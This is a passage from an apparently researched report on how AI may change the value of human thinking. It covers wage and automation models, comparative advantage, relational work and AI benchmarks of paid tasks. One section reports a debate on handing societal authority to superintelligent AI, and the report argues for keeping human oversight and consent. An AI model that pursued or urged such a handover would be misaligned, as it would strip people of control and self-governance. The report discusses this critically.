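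Suppose a consultant has three hours for three tasks. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the three qualities, so an hour on each gives an output of 1. If a machine does one task at quality s, the consultant can spend an hour and a half on each of the others, and output becomes s × 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25s. Ignoring the machine's cost, this is an improvement if s is above 0.44, which is less than half the quality the consultant achieves in an hour. With s at 0.9, output is 2.03, and handing over a second task raises it to 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.43. If the machine also did the last task, output would drop to 0.73. The consultant's remaining task is the bottleneck, so the firm would lose much of its output without the consultant.

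Gans and Goldfarb conclude that income from work can rise under partial automation, and that the usual exposure indices, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do, overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way. An index that correctly rated two-thirds of the consultant's tasks as exposed would still overstate the risk to the job.

How long the protection lasts depends on how many tasks are left. Imas points out that a firm has far more reason to automate the last human task in a job than one of twenty, because only automating the last one eliminates the salary. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, who mostly drive, than about management consultants, who combine seven or eight kinds of work. A reader commenting on the post adds that workers in partly automated jobs may become more and more valuable, then suddenly lose that value.

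Bottlenecks also form across a whole economy. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings Institution working paper by Kording and Marinescu (2025), divides production into intelligence tasks, which people could do remotely, and physical tasks, which require a physical presence. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they take. In the main version of the model, the two kinds of task are complements, meaning that each needs the other.

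Under the harmonic mean from the coders' example, one unit of physical input and one of intelligence produce an output of 1. Ten times as much intelligence raises output to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98, but it stays below 2 unless the physical input grows too. By then another unit of thinking is worth almost nothing, and the value has moved to the inputs that thinking must be combined with.

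Kording and Marinescu find that automation affects wages in two opposing ways. It raises output, which pushes wages up, and it crowds people out of thinking and into physical work, which pushes wages down. In their baseline simulation, which holds the quantity of AI fixed, wages first rise and then fall. When they let the quantity of AI double every six months, wages rise throughout the period of automation and level off later. They took a key number, how easily intelligence and physical work can replace each other, from research on labour and machinery in manufacturing, so the wage path is an illustration, not an estimate. Workers in the model also move freely between the two kinds of work, so it has no separate wage premium for trained minds.

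Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, separate workers by their relation to AI. Pay for people whom AI can replace falls with the price of AI, even while the economy grows. Pay for people who help to build AI rises faster than the economy. Pay for others, such as doctors and teachers, grows as fast as the economy, because AI makes them more productive without replacing them. Nobody becomes unemployed, because Jackson and Kanik assume that everyone supplies the same amount of work whatever it pays.

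### Lower pay without lost jobs

Imas and colleagues find cases in which pay falls but employment doesn't, even though people in their small model economy can stop working if the pay is too low. Before AI arrives, the twelve specialists (coders and writers) and two coordinators work in two firms of seven. Each specialist earns 4.15 and each coordinator earns 2.41, compared with 0.25 for staying at home.

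Then an AI appears that is about as capable as the average person working alone. Firms made up of about seven copies of it enter the market and push the product's price down to their production cost. All fourteen people keep their jobs, because a balanced human team still produces far more than seven copies of an average worker. But specialists' pay falls to 2.90 and coordinators' pay to 1.30, even though their skills haven't changed. If the human firms are organised as before, those wages imply that the price of their output has fallen by nearly a third.

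A specialist who earns 2.90 still makes more than eleven times what they would get by staying at home. The premium over staying at home has shrunk from 3.90 to 2.65, so scarcity is weaker but hasn't ended. It comes much closer to ending when the AI becomes better than everyone at both coding and writing, though no better at coordinating. Specialists then earn 0.39 and coordinators 0.48. They still find work because they cost less than half as much as a copy of the AI, which costs 1 to run. In this case scarcity ends without human thinking becoming obsolete, because firms still pay for it but people earn little more than they would by staying at home.

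In one version, coordinators become the best-paid people in the economy because each one makes many capable machines more productive. In another, the AI is no better than the best people at coding or writing, but it coordinates so well that a larger firm always produces more per copy of the AI. One AI firm then takes over the large market, and some coordinators lose their jobs. Specialists keep theirs in a smaller market, where that firm can't grow enough to gain its full advantage.

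Employment holds up in these cases partly because people accept very low pay. Imas and colleagues also tried a version where workers could earn 1 elsewhere, the same as the cost of running the AI. In one run, a firm using both people and AI gradually cuts its specialists to none as the AI's coding and writing scores rise from 3 to about 3.3, far below the 9 that human specialists reach in their best skill. In another run, the AI gets better at coordinating. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until it passes a threshold, then all lose them at once because AI-only firms can undercut their firm.

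In this model, anything that gives people a better alternative to badly paid work, such as savings or a generous benefit, can turn a fall in pay into a fall in employment. Imas and colleagues stress that these scenarios follow from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. The numbers are useful mainly for showing that pay and employment can diverge, and why.

### New work and who gets it

None of these models includes new kinds of work, which are one of the main ways human skill has become scarce again after automation. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, 18% of American workers between 2011 and 2023 held jobs introduced since 1970. New work pays more than additional jobs in old occupations because it requires expertise that few people have yet. A new speciality therefore tends to start with a pay premium, which lasts until enough people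 have learned it or machines can do it.

New work can be slow to arrive, but whether computers produced a late surge of it depends on how one decides what is new. Esposito and Zhang report that job titles added during the 1980s made up 3.8% of American work in 1990, while those added during the 1990s made up 11.4% in 2000, 23 years after the first mass-market personal computers. They also cite a count with a different baseline, in which the share in new work fell from 8.2% to 4.4% over the same decade.

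Much of the growth in employment came from new firms. American firms that first hired someone in 1978 or later employed 45.7 million people by 1998, while older firms had shed 5.7 million. Some of this would have happened without computers, since new firms are always replacing old ones, so Esposito and Zhang also compared industries. In industries where more of the work could be automated, existing firms had clearly fallen behind by 1982. New firms in those industries seem to have made up some of the difference by 1998, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no gain.

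People who lose their jobs to automation are usually not the ones who get the new jobs. Autor and Thompson note that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers, and they doubt that radiologists will become AI researchers if AI surpasses them at diagnosis. Their model suggests that when machines make someone's highest skill worthless, that person can't move up to harder work and has to compete for easier jobs, which lowers pay for the people already doing them. In the model, automation always raises total output but always leaves somebody worse off. Distance matters too, because new work clusters in dense places with many skilled people, according to evidence that Esposito and Zhang cite.

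Retraining helps workers who manage it but may do little for those who don't. In Jackson and Kanik's model, the ratio of AI builders' pay to the pay of workers AI replaces depends only on how productive AI is, so moving workers from one group to the other doesn't change it.

Even the 39% rise in accounting clerks' pay may have gone largely to people who were not clerks in 1980. The figure compares the average clerk of 1980 with the average clerk of 2018. By then, half a million fewer people held the job, and a clerk who had been 30 in 1980 was 68. Autor and Thompson could not reliably separate higher pay for the same kind of worker from a change in who did the work. Someone who was good at recording transactions and little else is probably not in the later average.

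## Whether human thinking could lose all its value

In most of the models so far, people keep at least one task that machines can't do, such as coordinating a team or finishing a consultant's job. Suppose instead that machines could do every paid task better than anyone alive. Autor and Thompson's second scenario, in which expertise loses its economic value, is a future of this kind, and forecasters disagree about how soon it might arrive. Economists usually argue that people would still be paid to think even then, because of comparative advantage, but this principle leaves open how low their pay could go.

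### Comparative advantage in numbers

Suppose a machine can write 20 reports or 10 patient care plans in an hour, and a person can write one of either. The machine is faster at both, but it gives up two reports for each plan it writes, while a person gives up only one, so the person has a comparative advantage in plans. If 10 people switch from reports to plans for an hour, they free a machine to write 20 reports in place of the 10 they would have written.

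The person's wage depends on the machine's rent. If the machine rents for $200 an hour, a plan it makes costs $20, so an employer will pay a person up to $20 for the hour it takes to write one. If the rent falls to $20 an hour, a plan costs $2, and an employer will pay no more than $2 for an hour of the person's time. The person's comparative advantage is as large as before and they still have a job, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage. The wage can never exceed a tenth of the machine's rent, and it would be lower if people could write all the plans anyone wanted.

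Whether a wage of $2 an hour means poverty depends on what else has become cheaper. An hour's pay still buys one plan or two reports, as it did when the wage was $20. But if bread has stayed at $4 a loaf, an hour's pay that used to buy five loaves now buys half of one.

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, applied the principle of comparative advantage to computers in 1960. In a passage that Langlois (2002) quotes in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, Simon wrote that machines had already replaced people as a source of power and in many simple, repetitive jobs. People kept their greatest advantage in flexible problem-solving, using their senses and hands, and moving over rough ground. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage* summarises his 1965 view that people and machines could both be fully employed however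 productive each was.

In a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, Simon also argued that economic institutions matter more than machines in determining how many people have work, noting that American unemployment was below 4% after half a century of rapid technical progress. He wrote that his own and his children's generations would face problems of scarcity, "not of intolerable abundance". Later writers have borrowed the phrase to describe a world without scarce labour, but Simon used it to dismiss that worry.

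Simon's principle has held up better than his list of tasks. The first item on the list was flexible problem-solving, which companies now sell AI systems to do. Langlois expected machines to remain narrow specialists for economic reasons, whatever AI research achieved, but general-purpose models have since become widespread. Neither point undermines the arithmetic behind Simon's principle, which works for any list of tasks.

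Noah Smith (2026), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a repost of an essay from two years earlier, argues that people could still have well-paid jobs alongside today's AI. In his example, a fixed amount of compute produces $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The compute therefore goes to engineering and the human doctor sees the patient, even though the AI is five times better at the doctor's job. Smith stresses that good jobs are possible, not certain, and that they depend on limits specific to AI, such as a shortage of compute or legal restrictions on data centres.

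The doctor earns $200 only while compute costs more than $1,000. If the cost of compute fell to $100 and an AI appointment were still worth five human ones, patients would pay a human doctor no more than $20. Smith doesn't expect the cost of compute to collapse. He argues that a richer society wants more of everything AI can make, so the cost of taking AI away from its best use keeps rising, however much compute there is. Comparative advantage would hold even if this prediction about demand were wrong.

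Another difficulty is that quantity can't always make up for quality. According to *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, few patients would choose a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had better results. Ten people who each write a passable plan may be as useful as one machine that writes ten, but five passable operations aren't worth one good one. In work like surgery, the price of human effort could fall to nothing, and surgeons would have to find work where quantity can make up for quality.

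### What happened to the horses

Horses had a comparative advantage too, but it did not keep most of them in work. In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that machines might replace human workers as tractors and lorries had replaced horses. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the number of horses in the United States had fallen 70% from its peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960. Horses still had plenty of work after canals and railways arrived, but that did not protect them from the internal combustion engine, which eventually replaced them in almost every role.

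In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) responds to readers who raised horses as an objection to his earlier argument that AGI would not make human labour worthless. He reports that other critics accepted his claim as worded but thought that labour could still become worth less than it costs to keep a person alive. Suppose a horse can do $4 of pulling a day but costs $10 a day to keep. Its work has value, but its owner will still get rid of it. Similarly, someone who earns $2 an hour for ten hours a day has a job but can't live on it if food and rent cost $40 a day.

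Noah Smith blames the horses' decline on competition for scarce resources. Feed became cheaper, but stables took up urban land and horses took up people's time, and once cars existed, that land and time were worth more in other uses. He thinks people and AI would compete for energy. Owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until many people couldn't afford fuel or food. He considers this unlikely because governments would probably step in, and because chip factories, whose cost doubles roughly every four years, limit compute more than energy does.

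A commenter on Tabarrok's post puts more weight on how easily workers can be copied. Raising a new human worker takes about 20 years and some $300,000, while starting another AI worker takes about 20 minutes. On this view, engines won because factories could mass-produce them, and a person would need a large enough advantage at a task to make up for the higher cost of adding another human worker.

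Unlike horses, people can take up new tools, own the machines, and vote to tax the machines' owners, which should help them. However, owning shares or receiving a benefit protects someone's income without raising the price of their thinking. A market can also shrink a great deal without vanishing. We still keep horses, mainly for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers, and *On comparative advantage and AGI* infers from this that no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them.

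### Wages tied to the cost of compute

How low pay could fall depends on the long-run price of compute. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) analyzes this for an economy in which AI can do all economically valuable work. Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, assumes that every kind of work takes a finite amount of compute and that the supply of compute grows without limit. In his model, this includes work that relies on a human touch, because enough extra compute can make up for whatever the machine lacks. He imagines an AI therapist that is always available, never tires and knows the patient perfectly, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human.

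Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to grow for the economy to keep growing, and if it doesn't, its price rises without limit. His examples include food and energy production, science and national defence. Supplementary work, such as the arts, hospitality, design or judging court cases, can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, and its price stays within bounds.

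In the long run, machines take on all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work. This is compatible with comparative advantage, even though machines write plans as well as reports instead of leaving all the plans to people. The number of people is fixed, which limits how many plans they can write. If buyers need both products, more reports are of little use without more plans, so machines have to write some plans too. People can go on writing plans alongside them. Each plan a person writes saves a tenth of a machine-hour, and the value of that saving is the person's wage.

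The same numbers can show what happens to a whole economy. Suppose 100 people work for an hour each, and output is the square root of the number of reports times the number of plans, so neither is useful without the other. Without machines, people can produce at most 50 of each, for an output of 50. With machines writing the reports, all 100 people write plans.

| Machine-hours | Output | Total pay | Labour share |
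|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 10 | 141 | 71 | 50% |
| 90 | 707 | 71 | 10% |
| 990 | 7,071 | 71 | 1% |

The table gives pay in units of output, so it shows what workers can buy. Their pay rises by 41% when the first machines arrive and then stays the same, while their share of output falls from 100% towards zero.

Restrepo proves a similar result for a very general economy. Throughout the transition, total wages are at least as high as they were before AI. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up an economy without AI and produce what they used to. Meanwhile, labour's share of income tends to zero, because compute grows without limit and the number of people doesn't. Quoting only one of these findings gives the wrong impression.

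Pay doesn't have to stay flat either. In a second version of the model, AI also does scientific research, which makes production more efficient. A production worker's wage then rises with technology under Restrepo's formula, but output rises faster, so labour's share of it still shrinks.

His guarantee covers only total wages, so people with a particular skill can still lose. If a shortage of compute limits automation, the change is gradual and workers have time to move between tasks. If compute is plentiful and automation is limited by algorithms, pay can rise or fall suddenly. When AI learns the last task that people with some skill can do, they have no other task to move to. Their pay then loses its scarcity premium and drops at once to the value of the compute they save.

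The guarantee also assumes that compute and skill are the only scarce resources. Workers who left to set up an economy without AI would need land, and they would have to outbid the owners of machines for it. Competition for land is how workers earning $2 an hour could go hungry when bread costs $4. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy, and he shows that the total of wages and income from land would still rise. Workers who own land would benefit more from this than those who rent.

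The fall in the labour share could also be a long way off. Restrepo puts the capacity of a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that of all the world's computers at about 10^21. On those figures, computing capacity would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8 million-fold to match eight billion brains, and only then would his upper limit on the labour share fall to a half. The comparison is crude, and the share could fall much sooner if AI needs less compute than a brain to do the same job.

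Restrepo's title refers to how little difference any group of workers would make to output. In the last row of the table, output would fall by half a per cent if half the workers stayed at home, compared with half if there were no machines. He nevertheless writes that AGI "does not render human skills obsolete", because each hour of work still saves some compute. In this report's terms, human thinking stops being scarce in his model without becoming obsolete.

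### When people have nothing to add

In Restrepo's model, wages stay above zero because compute always has another use. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, considers what happens when compute has no other use. In his model, people work by solving problems, and they differ in how many they can solve. A worker who gets stuck can ask someone more knowledgeable, and AI can be either the worker or the adviser.

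As long as there are more worthwhile problems than compute can handle, compute has a price and nobody is unemployed. People who know less than the AI work with its help, and people who know more handle the cases it can't solve. If there is more compute than problems to use it on, and the AI can work without a person, some compute sits idle and its price falls to zero. An hour of human time then saves no money, so everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. People who know more still earn something by handling the cases it can't solve. The rest of the income goes to whoever owns the problems, such as a firm that controls access to customers.

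The supply of problems needn't be fixed, because firms can create more by turning vague needs into clear tasks, collecting the data and arranging to check the results. Suppose a solved problem is worth $100 and the AI solves 80% of them, so an attempt is worth $80 on average. If this work costs $50 per problem, firms keep defining new ones until compute is scarce again, and each attempt earns the owner of the compute $30. If it costs $90, firms stop, and the compute sits idle.

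Garicano concludes that people would become obsolete, as horses did, only if three conditions held at once: AI could work on its own, there was more compute than worthwhile problems, and defining problems cost too much for new ones to use up the surplus compute. Better AI raises the level of knowledge below which people are redundant, but it also makes each problem more valuable to attempt. In the example, an AI that solved 95% of problems would again make them worth defining at a cost of $90. If AI also became good at defining and checking problems, that cost would fall.

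If the law or the nature of the work requires a person in every task and compute is abundant, all the income goes to people, because their time is the bottleneck. Pay also becomes more equal, because deep knowledge adds less when everyone has a capable, free assistant.

Garicano uses radiology as an example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 an AI model was beating them on some benchmarks. Demand for radiologists and their pay have since reached record highs. Garicano attributes this to liability and the variation between real cases, which keep a person involved in each one. This example shows how much a requirement for human involvement can be worth, but not what would happen if AI could do the whole job and hospitals were free to let it.

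Garicano and Restrepo disagree mainly about whether worthwhile work could run out. Garicano suggests more could be found in personal tuition, continuous medical care, large building projects and scientific research. If even one such use could absorb any amount of compute, the price of compute and wages would both stay above zero, though wages could still be very low.

### Goods that people want from people

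In both models, buyers don't mind who does the work as long as the result is good enough. Some buyers clearly do mind, and Imas bases a more hopeful forecast on this in *What will be scarce?* He argues that as automated goods become cheap, people have more money left over and spend more of it in what he calls the relational sector, where the human provider is part of what the customer is buying. He includes nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers, clergy and artists. In the United States, education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million people.

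Several kinds of evidence support the idea. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas also cites research that attributes over three-quarters of past shifts between farming, manufacturing and services to rising incomes rather than changing prices. He says Starbucks tried running its cafés with more automation and fewer staff, decided this was a mistake and started hiring more baristas.

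Imas has also run experiments on why people want such things. With Kristof Madarasz, he found that people would pay roughly twice as much for the same product once they learned that some participants, chosen at random, could not get it. With Graelin Mandel, he had people bid for art prints. When there was one copy instead of many, bids for human-made prints rose by 44% and bids for AI-generated ones by only 21%. Imas concludes that people see anything AI has made as easy to reproduce, however few copies exist.

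In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell shows that even a mild taste for human-made goods could in principle keep the labour share high. People in his example get satisfaction u from a quantity K of machine-made goods and a quantity L of human-made ones:

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-made goods only 1, so people could live well without any human-made goods. But prices depend on the value of the last unit, as with water and diamonds. If L stays at 1 while K grows, the share of spending that goes to human-made goods rises from 9% when K is 1 to 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. The share rises because machine-made goods become so plentiful that another one is worth almost nothing.

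Trammell then argues that this probably won't happen. Other things, such as natural beaches and historical artefacts, are scarce too. Some machine-made goods may also never lose their appeal, since buyers of weapons want more than their rivals have and few people would turn down extra years of life. Human-made goods also take time to enjoy, so someone with a much better way to spend the evening won't go to a human concert even if it is free.

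His main objection is that the model holds the range of machine-made goods fixed. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used it to predict that people would eventually spend nearly all their income on singers, once everyone had enough horses, cheese and yurts. Instead, people invented cars and telephones. Nobody else can make original Coca-Cola, but its share of American soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to less than a fifth today because other companies kept developing new drinks. A very capable AI would presumably be good at developing new products too.

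Imas claims only that the labour share won't fall to zero, not that it will hold up, and expects spending and jobs to move towards the relational sector. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell replies that what rich people buy today is a poor guide to what everyone will buy once they are equally rich. The rich have bought more human performance than the poor since the Dark Ages, and average incomes have grown hundreds of times since then, yet spending on performers is still a tiny part of the economy. Wages in the whole American arts, entertainment and recreation sector are less than 0.6% of national output.

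This reply is strong for performers but less decisive for nurses and teachers. Their share of employment is large, but most of that growth happened while no machine could nurse or teach, so we can't tell from the figures how many customers would still prefer a person if a machine did the job better. The print experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because it measures the value of exclusivity, not how much more people would pay for human work. Even if people valued a human-made product 44% more than an identical machine-made one, its maker would stay in business only if the machine's version cost at least 70% as much.

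The Starbucks customer is paying for a welcome and a note on the cup, which take very little thought, and the bidder is paying for a print that nobody else can have. Years of study would not raise the seller's pay in either case. An economy with plenty of such jobs could have high employment even though the premium for trained thinking had disappeared, and a law graduate might earn no more there than anyone else with a pleasant manner.

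Sometimes people pay for human thinking itself. Chess fans pay more to watch people than programs because they want to see a person find the move. Students may want a teacher who understands their confusion, and patients may want a therapist who has considered what they said. These examples are good evidence against obsolescence, but weaker evidence that human thinking in general would keep its premium, since a few stars may take most of the money. Trammell warns that a handful of top entertainers could keep labour's share of income high while typical wages shrank relative to the economy.

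### Thinking without a price

Much human thinking has never had a market price. People think to understand things they are curious about, to decide how to live, to agree or refuse to let others do things to them, and to keep watch on those who hold power over them. They would still have these reasons to think if the price of thinking fell.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) argues that human understanding is central to why people do science. He objects that plans to "automate science" treat it as a way of getting from problems to solutions. He expects new roles for people who work out what an AI's solution means, and many mathematicians also want to understand the proofs that AI gives them. A machine could explain a result better than any person, but it couldn't understand the result on someone's behalf.

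Narayanan compares the change in knowledge work to the arrival of ship's engines. Rowers lost their work, but someone still had to decide where the ship should go, and steering became a set of specialised jobs. The argument combines a forecast with a judgement about values. The forecast is that evaluating AI systems will resist automation, because machines are best at work whose results are easy to check. That forecast is wrong by definition if machines can do every paid task. The judgement is that people should keep control whatever machines can do, so no improvement in AI would refute it. Narayanan says that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would already be a disaster for human dignity and democratic government, even if the AI had good values.

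In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand control to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that, according to people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, some employees thought humanity would, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that once AI prevents deaths better than any person can, refusing to hand over control is irrational or even unethical. They point to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive less if the cars are safer. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

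Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI, but also that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions. He rejected the report the same day, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. Judging by their public statements, the executives disagree more about how much work to delegate than about who should govern.

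The self-driving car also illustrates the difference between reaching a goal and choosing one, though people who cite it may not intend this. Passengers hand over the driving because good driving has an agreed standard, which is arriving safely. They still choose the destination. Evidence that a machine is better at reaching a goal is a reason to let it do the work, but it can't show which goal to pursue. No measure like an accident rate can settle how to weigh safety against freedom or growth against leisure.

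Human consent can matter even when it adds no information. A surgeon asks for a patient's permission because it is the patient's body, even though the patient knows far less about surgery. If an AI could predict the patient's answer correctly every time, a hospital that relied on the prediction instead of asking would still be operating without consent.

Responsibility also rests with people. Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist quoted in *You cannot send an AI agent to jail* (2026), distinguishes accounting, which computers do very well, from accountability, which depends on human authority and judgement. A computer can't go to prison or feel embarrassed. A society could change its laws to hold machines formally responsible, but it would be hard to say what purpose punishing them would serve.

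Someone could answer that a sufficiently wise AI would also choose better goals for people than they choose for themselves. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using criteria derived from human values. Elon Musk expects humans to become something like pet Labradors once superintelligence arrives. A Labrador may be healthier and happier than it would be if it ran its own life. Whether that would be a good future depends on how much it matters for people to govern their own lives, which productivity figures don't measure. For anyone who thinks self-governance matters, human judgement isn't obsolete, because a better decision by someone else doesn't replace their own.

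The harder problem is whether people would do these things well. An overseer who can't follow what a system is doing can only approve it, and voters who don't understand their options can't meaningfully choose between them. Losing junior work would make this worse, because that work trains people to check machines. Narayanan describes a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for tasks they haven't mastered and lose what little skill they had. He tries to learn a task himself before he delegates it, and resists using AI agents as black boxes. If people could no longer earn money by thinking, fewer would have a reason to make that effort.

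Societies could decide to pay for oversight. A law that required a responsible person in every medical, legal or military decision would prevent AI from acting alone in those fields. In Garicano's model, income flows to people even when compute costs nothing, provided that AI cannot act alone. The law would support wages only as far as governments enforced it, including against competitors abroad who had no such rule. People would also earn those wages for being answerable, whether or not they thought hard, unless someone checked that they did.

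## Tests of AI on paid work and experiments with workers

Some researchers give AI systems work that professionals have already done and compare the results. Others run experiments in which AI competes with people or helps them. Both methods let researchers estimate quantities that economists had to assume in their models, especially q, the chance that a machine's output is usable.

### Office work, judged by experts

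Patwardhan and colleagues built GDPval, OpenAI's test, around 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American output. In each sector they picked the five or so occupations with the largest total pay among those done mostly on a computer, including film editors, compliance officers and estate agents. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report or spreadsheet, which takes an expert seven hours on average to produce.

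Other professionals in the same occupation judged a subset of 220 tasks. They ranked unlabelled AI and human versions of the work, and each comparison took over an hour. They could sometimes have identified the AI's version, since some models have a recognisable style and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts comparing the same pair agreed only 71% of the time, so the rankings partly reflected taste.

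The main score is the share of comparisons in which the expert rates the AI's version at least as good as the human's. Because ties count in the AI's favour, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. When OpenAI published the test in 2025, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. According to AIgazine, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking, released that December, scored 70.9%, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74.1%.

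Those scores are a year old. In September 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) ran OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra on GDPval tasks and counted 24 steps per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Fewer steps may make an attempt quicker, but step counts don't measure whether an expert would prefer the result.

Some of the early failures had little to do with thinking. GPT-5 left black squares in more than half of the PDF files it made. Patwardhan and colleagues added instructions to check the work and look at the finished pages, which removed the squares and raised the share of comparisons GPT-5 won by 5 percentage points. Failures that a paragraph of instructions can fix give human experts very little lasting protection.

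GDPval is also easier than the jobs it represents. Each request contains all the information the AI needs, whereas office workers often have to work out what the task is. The AI's results got worse when the researchers supplied less context. GDPval leaves out work that depends on unwritten know-how, a company's own software or talking to other people.

### Whole freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, built the *Remote Labor Index* from freelance projects (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, they collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork and kept the 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. These include animated advertisements, architectural plans, 3D product models, audio editing and data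 analysis. The average project took a freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, although half cost $200 or less.

Three trained evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, had put Fable 5 at 16.1% in July 2026. The Decoder explains that this figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators could finish. Even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%.

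Part of the rise came from better tools and larger budgets. In October 2025 each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. The limit later rose to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second AI also now reviews each draft as a demanding client would, and the first then revises it. An employer could buy these improvements too, so the higher rate is real, but it reflects more than progress in the models. A pass also doesn't always save money. If each attempt used the full $150, trying Fable 5 first on every project would save money only if at least about 24% of attempts succeeded, even with free checking.

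One brief asked for a new version of a client's engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's design was much better than those of earlier models, but a client would not have accepted it because the metal prongs holding the stone looked careless. The index counts this as a complete failure. Yet a jeweller might have needed only an hour or two to fix the prongs in the AI's file, and would then have lost most of the paid hours on the job. The automation rate can therefore understate displacement, because it excludes projects that AI nearly finishes.

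The opposite error occurs when nobody looks closely. GPT-5.5 was asked to design a bathroom and deliver a 3D model with realistic pictures of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model was crude and untextured. The researchers also tried replacing their human evaluators with an AI judge, which they had adjusted to match human verdicts on older models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the judge passed 18.8% and human evaluators passed 8.33%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. To catch the problem with the bathroom, a checker had to open the design file in the proper program and inspect it, and operating such programs is one of the things current agents do worst. So in mid-2026, people could catch errors in this work that an AI checker could not.

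### Why the scores lie so far apart

Experts rated GPT-5.2's work at least as good as a professional's in about 71% of GDPval comparisons, but the model completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects. Its settings differed between the two tests, though that can hardly explain a gap this wide.

A project fails if an important part of it fails. If an AI got each part right 70% of the time, and the parts succeeded or failed independently, it would complete 17% of projects with five parts and less than 3% of projects with ten. In the 2025 results of the Remote Labor Index, 36% of failed projects had missing or unfinished pieces and 15% had inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed between views. Nearly half were of poor quality, which suggests that the kind of work matters as well as its length. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the freelance projects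 in the Remote Labor Index include a lot of film, sound and 3D design.

The judges also answer different questions. GDPval experts choose the better of two reports, so a professional's report can lose by being only slightly worse. Remote Labor Index evaluators judge whether a client who had asked for something specific would accept the work or send it back. Because the two tests differ in all these ways at once, their scores can't show how much of the gap each difference causes.

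Scores on two other tests differ nearly as much, even though both include finance and law. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5% on multi-hour tasks from investment banking, corporate law and consulting. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report that the best model scores 12% on a test of eleven fields, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading. They chose fields where they expect AI to earn the most money and left out government, real estate and insurance.

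The people who write a test decide how hard it is, so scores of 12% and 75.5% are not estimates of how much of the economy AI can do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents for the research group Epoch AI. They expect AI to become more useful in practice as its scores on these tests rise, but argue that the tasks are too well defined for high scores to mean that AI could take over a whole profession. A rise in scores on the same set of projects is more informative than any single score, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold in nine months.

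### How long a task can AI finish?

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how long a task can be before AI usually fails at it. It times skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists, who are paid to attempt software tasks. AI agents attempt the same tasks, and software checks the results. For each agent, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a person needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

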